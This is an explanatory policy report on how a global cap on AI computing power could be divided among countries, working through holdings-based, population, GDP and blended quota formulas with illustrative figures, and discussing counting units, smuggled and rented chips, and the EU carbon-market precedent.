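# How to divide a global AI compute cap among countries: quotas by existing holdings, population, GDP and blends

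## What a national compute quota is and why a cap raises the question

A national compute quota is a limit on the AI computing power that one country may hold under an international agreement. No country has one today. If governments agreed to cap the world's total AI computing power, they would have to decide how much of that total each country could have. Agreeing on the shares would be hard, because the United States holds far more of this computing power than any other country, while most of the world's people live in countries that have little.

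In AI policy, "compute" means the computing power available for training and running AI models. During training, a model learns from data. Running a trained model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. Both stages depend on AI chips, which are processors built mainly for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak number of 8-bit operations that an Nvidia H100 chip performs per second, roughly 2,000 trillion, so a chip with twice that peak counts as two.

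### Why compute is the thing to limit

An AI model also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but a treaty would have trouble controlling these. Data and algorithms can be copied easily and sent across borders in seconds, but chips cannot. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing compute on that contrast. Outsiders can detect large AI projects because these take thousands of chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Governments can withhold chips from buyers, owners can report computing power as a number that inspectors can check, and very few firms make the chips.

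*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of enforcement methods for AI agreements, describes an AI chip supply chain with a few choke points. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with so few plants to watch, governments could track every new AI chip and, if necessary, halt all production.

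Counting the chips that already exist is harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. One concealed room would add little to a quota of millions of H100e, but 300 sites just under 10 megawatts could together house nearly 3 million.

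Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their case. Some dangerous specialised models need little compute, better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and control over compute could concentrate power. They advise exempting small-scale computing from any regime. They list redistributing AI development across countries, as a quota formula would, among the possible uses of compute policy, but note that the paper's many authors disagree about which of these uses would be desirable.

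### A limit on a training run and a cap on a stock

"Compute cap" has two meanings, which lead to very different treaties. One kind of cap limits the total number of calculations in a single training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The other limits a country's stock of chips, measured by their speed in operations per second or H100 equivalents (H100e).

A limit on the size of training runs does not limit the stock of chips. Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A data centre of 100,000 H100e, working at half its peak speed, performs that many operations in a little under three hours. Its owner could therefore complete eight permitted runs a day, or skip training and use the chips to run copies of existing models for millions of customers. The owner could also build ten more such centres.

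The best-known treaty drafts limit individual training runs. The main provision of one from 2023 is called a "global compute cap", but it is a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, with the same threshold for everybody. The 2025 version, which Koopmanschap and Barten list under Miotti and colleagues, backs the ban with on-site inspectors, a registry of chip locations, an authority that approves training runs, and kill-switches in the hardware.

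The most detailed draft comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit all training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would cover a training run the size of the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100e in one place, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Running at half its peak speed, the largest cluster exempt from that rule would need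 about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

These rules are the same for every country, and the body of the MIRI proposal gives no country a share of anything. A state could hold ten million H100e, provided that inspectors could see what the chips were doing. The proposal therefore avoids the most divisive question a cap would raise, which is how to divide compute among countries, but some questions of distribution remain. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues also suggest attracting other states with benefits that include access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and somebody would have to decide how much access to give.

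Limits on chip production raise the question more directly. If factories may make only a limited number of chips a year, buyers cannot all have as many as they want. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found caps on chip production in two, one of them MIRI's. Their tables of policies have no entry for national shares, but this is weak evidence that no such scheme exists, because they studied verification and enforcement and left out proposals that deal only with institutions. A plan that divides a world total among named countries may well have been published. The closest legal equivalent was the set of country caps that the United States wrote into its chip-export rules in January 2025 and abandoned that May. Any national quota calculated from the formulas below is therefore arithmetic on public data, and nobody has proposed it.

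The main reason to cap the stock of chips is that limits on training runs, though much easier to write, become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data steadily make models trained with the same number of operations more capable, which is why they add restrictions on AI research to their limits on training. A run limit also doesn't limit how many copies of a model work at once. A cap on the stock restricts both training and inference, whatever the algorithms. But it is a blunt measure that takes chips away from hospitals and weapons laboratories alike, and the MIRI team chose instead to keep existing AI applications available.

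### Why a total has to be divided

Let H₁, H₂ and so on stand for the compute that each party to an agreement holds, and let C be the cap. A limit on training runs sets a condition that each country can meet by itself; Brazil can tell whether it complies by looking at its own data centres. A cap on the stock sets a condition on the sum:

H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ ≤ C

Once the sum has reached C, Brazil may install another 10,000 H100e only if somebody else removes 10,000. The inequality doesn't specify who that should be, so the treaty has to include a rule to avoid leaving it to circumstance.

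Negotiators could try to avoid deciding how to divide the cap. They could leave the total unallocated and let countries build until it is full, but then the fastest builders would take most of it and everyone would have a reason to hurry. Freezing all countries at their present holdings divides the cap in proportion to those holdings. A single ceiling for every country, say one million H100e each, limits the total to one million H100e times the number of parties, but it divides that total equally, and with some 190 parties most of the shares would go unused. An auction divides the cap by ability to pay. If the chips were in a common pool under international control, the parties would argue over how to divide machine hours instead of machines. Letting countries trade quotas changes who ends up with the compute, but they need quotas before they can trade.

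### The general form of a quota formula

All the formulas share one skeleton:

quota of country *i* = *sᵢ* × C

Here *sᵢ* is the country's share, a number between 0 and 1, and the shares of all parties add up to 1. Most rules get the share from some measurable quantity *x* by dividing the country's amount by everybody's:

*sᵢ* = *xᵢ* / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The sum runs over the parties only. When a new country joins, everyone else's share shrinks unless the parties raise the cap.

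The families of formula differ in what they put in the place of *x*:

- A holdings-based quota, also known as grandfathering, gives each country a share equal to its part of the compute that existed at a fixed date or period, the baseline.
- A per-capita quota follows population, so that every person in the world counts the same (a cousin of this rule counts every state the same).
- A GDP-weighted quota follows national output, which the parties may convert at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), a conversion that allows for differences in price levels.
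- A blended formula works out the shares under two or more of these criteria and takes their weighted average, with weights that the parties fix beforehand.

An invented example shows how much the choice of quota rule matters. Three countries hold 100 units of compute between them, and the cap is also 100 units, so total compute does not have to fall. Country A has 70 units, 10% of the population and 50% of the GDP. Country B has 20 units, 40% of the population and 30% of the GDP. Country C has 10 units, 50% of the population and 20% of the GDP.

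| Rule | Quota of A | Quota of B | Quota of C | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100% |
| Population | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40% |
| GDP | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80% |
| Half holdings, half population | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70% |

The fill rate is the share of the cap that countries could use on the first day. It is the sum of each country's quota or holdings, whichever is smaller, divided by the cap. Under the population rule, A has to switch off 60 of its 70 units, while B and C receive quota for 60 units they do not own. Unless A ships its chips to them, more than half of the permitted compute goes unused at the start.

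Under the population rule, the fill rate also depends on the size of the cap. At a cap of 50 units, A gets 5 units, B 20 and C 25, and the fill rate rises to 70% because B can now fill its whole quota. The holdings rule has a fill rate of 100% at any cap up to the present total. Although the share and the cap are separate numbers that the parties could settle one after the other, a government that dislikes its share will probably ask for a looser cap.

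### The politics in December 2026

No government has publicly proposed negotiating a cap of this kind. The pressure to slow down has come largely from the companies. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for developers to make their models more capable at a slower pace, partly because AI had advanced so fast since about the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expected progress to "seem fast". His second essay, of November 30, proposes principles for a law. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators would block the training or release of models that pass a threshold without a matching gain in safety. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible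 limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). So neither company is asking for a limit on chips.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on companies' development inputs, including compute, as the most representative version of pacing so far, though it says nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. It argues that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so American labs that gave up much of their compute would lose less ground than the number of chips suggests. If that is right, a large holder that gives up a chip loses less capability than a small holder gains by receiving it. This reasoning fits training better than inference, where twice the chips serve twice the users.

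US President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.) A quota treaty would be a strong form of the regulation he opposed.

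The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI shortly before September 24, when *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on it. On September 26 they announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue by November. In a November 10 speech covered by *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents. He did not mention quantities of compute.

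Trump and Xi's hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 added little. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The incident channel remained an agreement in principle of unclear scope, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone for him, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent reported a further understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans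 in charge of military AI* points out that this appears in no written statement and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A cap on chips would require much more of both governments, since each would have to let the other count its data centres.

Meanwhile, Washington already divides compute on its own terms. Three days before the meeting, it issued new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would keep more of the world's compute in the United States if he carried it out. He and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

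## Decide what to count: chips located, owned or used

Oracle, an American company, has a data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. Its tenants are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. If Indonesia, the United States and China each had a quota, the chips in Batam could count against the quota of the country where they are located, the country whose company owns them, or the country whose engineers run models on them. Negotiators have to decide which country's quota such chips count against before they can use any formula. They need the count to set shares based on existing holdings, and even if shares are based on population or GDP, inspectors need it to check whether each country is within its quota.

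The choice matters most for China, whose share of the world's AI compute comes out anywhere between 5% and 18%.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute located in the country, in H100e | Deliveries from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Number of chips located in the country | Same deliveries | n/a | 18% |
| Performance of known clusters in the country | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
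| Compute owned by the country's companies, in H100e | End of 2025 | over 70% (five companies only) | just over 5% |
| Compute owned by the country's companies, in gigawatts | Published 2026 | n/a | 11.5% |

All five rows use data from Epoch AI. The 72% and 10% come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises a database built from customs records and estimates of China's own chip production. Customs records are useful here because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, as 何 explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). The chip count comes from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter's account of the same database. The cluster figures come from Epoch AI's list of known GPU clusters, which is older than the customs data and covers only sites that researchers could identify. These differences probably explain part of the gap between 15% and 10%.

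Under a cap of 20 million H100e, one percentage point equals 200,000 H100e. The difference between a 5% share and an 18% share is therefore 2.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Meta owned less than that at the end of 2025.

### Chips, operations or gigawatts

Chips are the easiest thing for an inspector to count, but they differ too much in computing power to serve as a unit. According to Banyan Hill, China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip sent to China had about half the power of the average chip sent elsewhere. A quota in chips would also favour whoever could replace old processors fastest, since a chip five times as fast would still count as one chip.

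The H100e avoids this because it measures speed, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of these numbers, calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications, which can differ from real performance. The sales estimates are also rough, with most 90% confidence intervals for particular chips spanning about a factor of two.

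US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second give it a TPP of about 16,000 (the rules count in trillions). Most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is about the same at any precision, and they rank the same by TPP as by H100e. The two measures differ for chips without an 8-bit mode, because Epoch AI calculates their H100e from their 16-bit speed. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second also has a TPP of 16,000, but it counts as only half an H100e because its speed is compared with the H100's 8-bit speed. A country with many such chips would want its quota in H100e, since each chip would then use up less of it.

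Outsiders can estimate electric power from substations and cooling equipment, but using it as the unit would change countries' shares considerably. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data and gives China about 5% of world compute in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts. Chinese chips are less efficient, so a Chinese-owned gigawatt delivers about 40% of the compute that a gigawatt delivers elsewhere. If negotiators set quotas in gigawatts, China would get far less compute from each unit of quota than the United States would. The cap would also loosen over time, because every new generation of chips does more work with the same electricity. And the treaty would have to specify whether to count the power drawn by the chips or by the whole data centre, which is roughly twice as much.

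All of these units count every operation equally, but serving AI agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI has built an index of how many agent requests a chip could handle at once. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this index with ordinary 8-bit compute, which grew only 2.6-fold. Both figures cover the year up to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Russian summary *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), which adds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of this inference capacity but only 50% of peak compute. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, so measuring by this index would probably put China's share below the H100e figure. The index is a calculated potential, though, and a test with the Kimi K3 model reached only about half the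 predicted throughput.

H100e is the most workable unit for a treaty drafted today, mainly because public estimates already use it. The treaty would need a clause for reviewing the unit, because a country could otherwise swap its chips for others with the same peak speed and more memory, and serve several times as many users without using more of its quota.

### The country of the building, the owner or the tenant

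A chip's location is easier to verify than its owner or user. Inspectors can visit the building, the host government can cut its power, and customs records track chips across borders, though imperfectly. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster data, warns that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since customers can reach many of them through cloud services.

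Counting chips by owner would put most of the world's AI compute under the US quota. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies that run data centres on the largest scale (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of it. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total, while Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Since the American companies often build abroad, their data centres in Europe and Asia would also count against the US quota, and a host country could have a great deal of compute on its soil but almost none counted against its own quota.

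Ownership is also easy to rearrange on paper. A company could move 500,000 H100e from one country's account to another's just by selling shares in a holding company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to companies without strict legal criteria, because developers and outside investors share in some data centres, such as Meta's planned Hyperion site, through joint ventures or special-purpose companies. That is adequate for analysis, but a treaty would need stricter criteria.

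Counting chips by who uses them comes closest to what a cap is meant to limit, since a lab's research and products depend on the chips it can run, whoever owns them. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably over 1 million, though both rented nearly all of it. But rental contracts change quickly. This year Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. If the two companies had been from different countries, a rule based on use would have moved that compute from one country's quota to the other's, even though the chips stayed in place.

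Negotiators would also have to decide who the user is. When a hospital in Brazil sends questions to a model that an American lab runs on chips in Virginia, the tenant of the chips is American and the person who benefits is Brazilian. Epoch AI's estimates cover the tenants of chips but not the tenants' customers. To trace use to those customers, inspectors would need the labs' customer records, which no government is likely to let foreigners read.

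### Smuggled chips

American export controls bar the most advanced chips from China, but traders evade the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It bases this range on two estimates. One counts chips that left the legal supply chain, according to indictments and press investigations, and scales up the total by assuming that about a quarter of the trade has been uncovered (the range is 10% to 80%). Its median is about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each sells, and its median is about 700,000.

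The known cases of alleged chip smuggling to China alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, and two of them make up about 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appear to hold some 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. Many of the allegations are still unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Trade statistics offer a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Inspectors could make the same comparison for any pair of countries.

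Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between the 5% that Chinese companies own and the 10% located in China, because the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI says that 300,000 H100e is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those sources. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips gives about 1.9 million, or 9% of a world stock of 20 million. The low and high estimates would give 7% and 14%.

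A smuggled chip should count against the quota of the country where it runs. If it counted against no quota, a few hundred thousand H100e would fall outside the cap, and smuggling would be the easiest way to exceed a quota. Negotiators could instead count smuggled chips against the country they were smuggled from, which would give Malaysia or Singapore a strong reason to police its ports. But the buyers would then keep the chips while another country's quota was used up.

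Whether the same chips should also raise China's entitlement is a separate question, which arises only under holdings-based rules. Suppose the world total and the cap are both 20 million H100e, and China holds 2 million, 660,000 of them smuggled. If the baseline includes all chips, China's quota is 2 million. If it leaves out the smuggled ones, the quota falls to about 1.4 million and China has to retire about 600,000. The United States would surely insist on leaving them out, since counting them would reward the evasion of American law. China, where reselling these chips is legal, would gain by declaring them only if they counted towards the baseline.

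### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also use chips in other countries, and renting them there has generally been legal, within limits on end use and on sanctioned firms. ChinaTalk's November 2026 model estimates that this remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models, which takes large clusters. That third equals about 1.2 million H100 chips, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk describes the figures as illustrative and has revised them sharply. In April it estimated that remote access provided more than a third of all Chinese compute, and its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a podcast recorded in the week of the new American rule, still gave two-fifths.

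By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold roughly 94% of the tracked overseas compute with links to Chinese tenants. Johor and Batam together added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to install 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), returned the applications without action.

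If chips count towards the quota of the country where they are located, chips in Malaysia use up Malaysia's quota. Malaysia could then rent its share to Chinese, American or Malaysian companies. Governments could in effect trade quotas this way, even if the treaty banned selling them. A populous country with a large quota and little hardware would earn income from renting. A rich country could use more than its own limit by renting chips abroad, and the global total would still be under the cap.

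If the treaty counts chips by who uses them, the chips in Johor count against China's quota, and the treaty needs a test of who is a Chinese user. The rule BIS issued on November 16 is a working model of such a test. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The test covers firms whose ultimate parent is Chinese and intermediaries that knowingly serve them. BIS will treat a data centre that refuses to answer questions about its customers as a potential violator.

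The rule also shows how a use-based count can miss computing. It exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank videos and advertisements, but an inspector would struggle to confirm that a cluster does nothing else. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States, so that company could move its computing to Virginia.

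It is better to count chips toward the quota of the country where they are located and to require every party to report foreign tenants above some threshold. From these reports, other governments would at least learn when a country was using far more than its quota, though they would still have to decide what to do about it. The examples that follow count holdings by location because inspectors can check location by themselves and because customs-based shares are available.

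### An example with a cap of 20 million H100e

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 added up to around 20 million H100e. Some were still in boxes or on the way to a data centre, so between 12 and 16 million H100e were in operation, depending on the delay between sale and installation. A treaty should count the chips in boxes as well. By late 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave was bringing new hardware into service within weeks, so a full warehouse could become a working cluster before inspectors returned. Epoch AI's total excludes manufacturers' unsold stock and the chips of smaller designers, but includes chips that owners have thrown away.

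The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025. Multiplying that by Li's 2.6 gives about 31 million by mid-2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep up that pace, the total will be between 45 and 50 million by the end of December 2026, and a cap of 20 million would then require the world to give up more than half of its AI compute. The example still uses the stock at the end of 2025 because total holdings at that date equal the cap, so any loss a country takes under a formula is due only to the formula.

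The table gives the inputs for every formula, with each party's share of the world total in brackets. All figures are for 2025 and rounded. Population, in millions, follows the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, and GDP, in trillions of dollars, follows the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025. Negotiators would use the newest editions, but a 3% revision to one country's GDP would move its share by less than a percentage point.

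| Party | Holdings (million H100e) | Population (million) | GDP at market rates ($ trillion) | GDP at PPP ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 (72%) | 347 (4.2%) | 30.6 (26.1%) | 30.6 (14.8%) |
| China | 2.0 (10%) | 1,416 (17.2%) | 19.4 (16.6%) | 41.0 (19.8%) |
| European Union | 0.8 (4%) | 450 (5.5%) | 21.1 (18.0%) | 29.4 (14.2%) |
| United Kingdom | 0.2 (1%) | 70 (0.9%) | 4.0 (3.4%) | 4.5 (2.2%) |
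| Japan | 0.4 (2%) | 123 (1.5%) | 4.3 (3.7%) | 6.8 (3.3%) |
| India | 0.2 (1%) | 1,464 (17.8%) | 4.1 (3.5%) | 17.7 (8.6%) |
| Gulf states | 0.4 (2%) | 61 (0.7%) | 2.4 (2.0%) | 4.6 (2.2%) |
| Africa | 0.02 (0.1%) | 1,550 (18.8%) | 3.0 (2.6%) | 11.0 (5.3%) |
| Rest of the world | 1.58 (7.9%) | 2,751 (33.4%) | 28.3 (24.1%) | 61.4 (29.7%) |
| World | 20 | 8,232 | 117.2 | 207 |

The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. China's figures exclude Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which are counted in the rest of the world.

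The holdings column is partly estimate and partly assumption, and no institution has published it in this form. The American and Chinese rows apply Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% to a total of 20 million. Those shares cover deliveries up to June 2026, and the American share has been rising. Banyan Hill puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, which implies roughly 69% of the stock at the end of 2025. But 何 reports an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 75% of frontier capacity at that date, and 72% lies between the two.

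Europe 2031 estimates the European share at about 5%, which the table divides between the EU and the UK in a ratio of four to one. This slightly overstates both shares because it leaves nothing for Norway, Switzerland or Iceland. The split of the remaining 2.6 million is an assumption based on two sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that Britain, Germany and Japan, all strong in traditional supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says on the ChinaTalk podcast that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia import far more AI chips for the size of their economies than almost anyone else, so the table gives the largest part to the rest of the world. Negotiators could replace these guesses with data from Epoch AI's import database, last updated in November 2026.

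Announced projects do not count as holdings. Epoch AI's cluster list includes a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030. Its capacity is very roughly estimated at 20 million H100e, which would fill the entire cap.

### How many chips to retire, and the fill rate

Two numbers describe what a formula does on its first day: the fill rate F and the number of H100e that each country must retire. A country *i* with holdings *Hᵢ* and quota *Qᵢ* must retire

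*Rᵢ* = the larger of *Hᵢ* − *Qᵢ* and 0

A country can retire a chip by destroying it, storing it under seal or selling it to a party with quota to spare. The two measures are linked. A country keeps the smaller of its quota and its holdings, so all countries together keep F × C, the fill rate times the cap, and must retire everything else:

total to retire = total holdings − F × C

If holdings and the cap are both 20 million H100e, a fill rate of 80% means removing 4 million. With mid-2026 holdings of about 31 million, the same fill rate would mean removing 15 million, and even a formula that filled the whole cap would remove 11 million. Sales between countries can bring the total down towards that minimum but not below it.

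A treaty that sets quotas by one definition of holdings and checks them by another can put a country over its quota on the first day. Suppose each country's quota equals the compute on its territory, as in the table, but inspectors count chips against the country that uses them. If ChinaTalk's figure of a fifth applied at the end of 2025, China used 2 million H100e at home and rented another 500,000 abroad. It would start 500,000 over its quota and would have to give up the rented chips. The host countries would then have 500,000 H100e of unused quota, and the fill rate would drop to 97.5%.

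Fill rates calculated from this table will also be a little too high, because it treats the EU, the Gulf states, Africa and the rest of the world as single parties, so spare quota in one country can cover an excess in another. If Malaysia were over its quota and Pakistan far under, the table would show no problem, but Malaysia would still have to retire chips. The uncertain split of the smaller holdings matters less, because moving 200,000 H100e from one row to another changes the fill rate by at most one percentage point, as long as quotas do not depend on holdings.

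## Quotas in proportion to existing holdings

Grandfathering is the simplest formula to apply. If *Hᵢ* is a country's holdings on the baseline date, H the world total on that date and C the cap, then

quota of country *i* = (*Hᵢ* / H) × C

Negotiators can set every country's quota by multiplying its holdings by the same number, C / H, which is the cap divided by the world's existing stock. If the cap equals the stock, that number is 1 and no country has to retire any chips, while a cap of half the stock requires every country to retire half its chips.

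The table applies the formula to the example, in millions of H100e. The last column keeps the cap at 20 million but assumes the stock has grown to 31 million, its probable size in mid-2026, with every party's share unchanged. All the quotas are calculated from the example's inputs, and nobody has proposed them.

| Party | Quota at a cap of 20 (nothing to retire) | Quota at a cap of 10 (and the same number to retire) | To retire at a cap of 20 if the stock is 31 |
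|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| China | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| European Union | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| India | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gulf states | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Africa | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rest of the world | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| World | 20 | 10 | 11 |

The fill rate is 100% in all three cases. As long as the cap is no larger than the existing stock, no country's quota exceeds its holdings, so every country can fill its quota on the first day. Other formulas reach 100% only if the cap is low enough that even the country with the least compute relative to its share can fill its quota. This advantage depends on a recent baseline, because with an old one some countries will hold more than their quotas and others less.

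An equal percentage cut removes very different numbers of chips from different countries. If the cap is half the current stock, the United States retires 7.2 million H100e, more than all other countries own combined, but it still has about seven times as much compute as China. If each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, as ChinaTalk argues, halving every country's chips sets each back about the same number of steps and leaves the capability gaps between them unchanged. Africa keeps 10,000 H100e, about as many as one 10-megawatt data centre holds.

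### The case for starting from holdings

If the cap equalled the current stock of compute and quotas matched existing holdings, every data centre could keep running, though companies would lose the growth they had planned. Countries also wouldn't need to ship chips to one another to fill their quotas. If a formula gave China more quota than it has chips, the quickest way to fill the gap would be to ship it American-designed processors, and US export rules restrict those shipments.

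Quotas in proportion to existing holdings also protect money already spent. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) values an H100 at $30,000. At that price, every million H100e that a formula takes out of service wastes up to $30 billion of hardware, plus the buildings and power connections around it. The true figure is lower because newer chips cost less for the same speed. This practical argument holds whether or not early builders also have a moral claim to their share. The companies with the most to lose have influence with the US government, whose participation matters most because a cap without the United States would cover little more than a quarter of the compute in the example.

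Finally, the formula needs only one number per country, which inspectors have to collect anyway to check compliance. But a counting error does more damage than under other formulas, because it changes a country's quota as well as the amount it has to retire. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered and approaches it both by adding up the chips China could have obtained and by working back from what its models need for training and use. Even the world total is uncertain. Epoch AI's database showed more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and by May Epoch AI estimated about 20 million for the end of 2025. Some of that increase probably comes from later sales data.

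### Free allowances in the European carbon market

The best-documented trial of grandfathering is the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), which has capped the carbon dioxide emissions of power stations and heavy industry since 2005. A company must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits and can trade allowances with other companies. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave away at least 95% of the allowances, mostly in proportion to past emissions. The free allowances made the system much easier for industry to accept, as defenders of grandfathering would predict.

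Free allocation also made power companies a great deal of money. If a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour and an allowance for one tonne sells for €20, each extra megawatt-hour uses up allowances worth €18. The owner got them free but could have sold them, so adds most of that €18 to the price of electricity. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, estimated that generators passed on to customers between 60% and 100% of the value of their allowances.

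The governments had also issued too many allowances. When the EU published the first verified emissions in April 2006, they were lower than the number of allowances, and the price of an allowance fell by more than half within weeks. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because companies could not carry unused allowances into the next phase.

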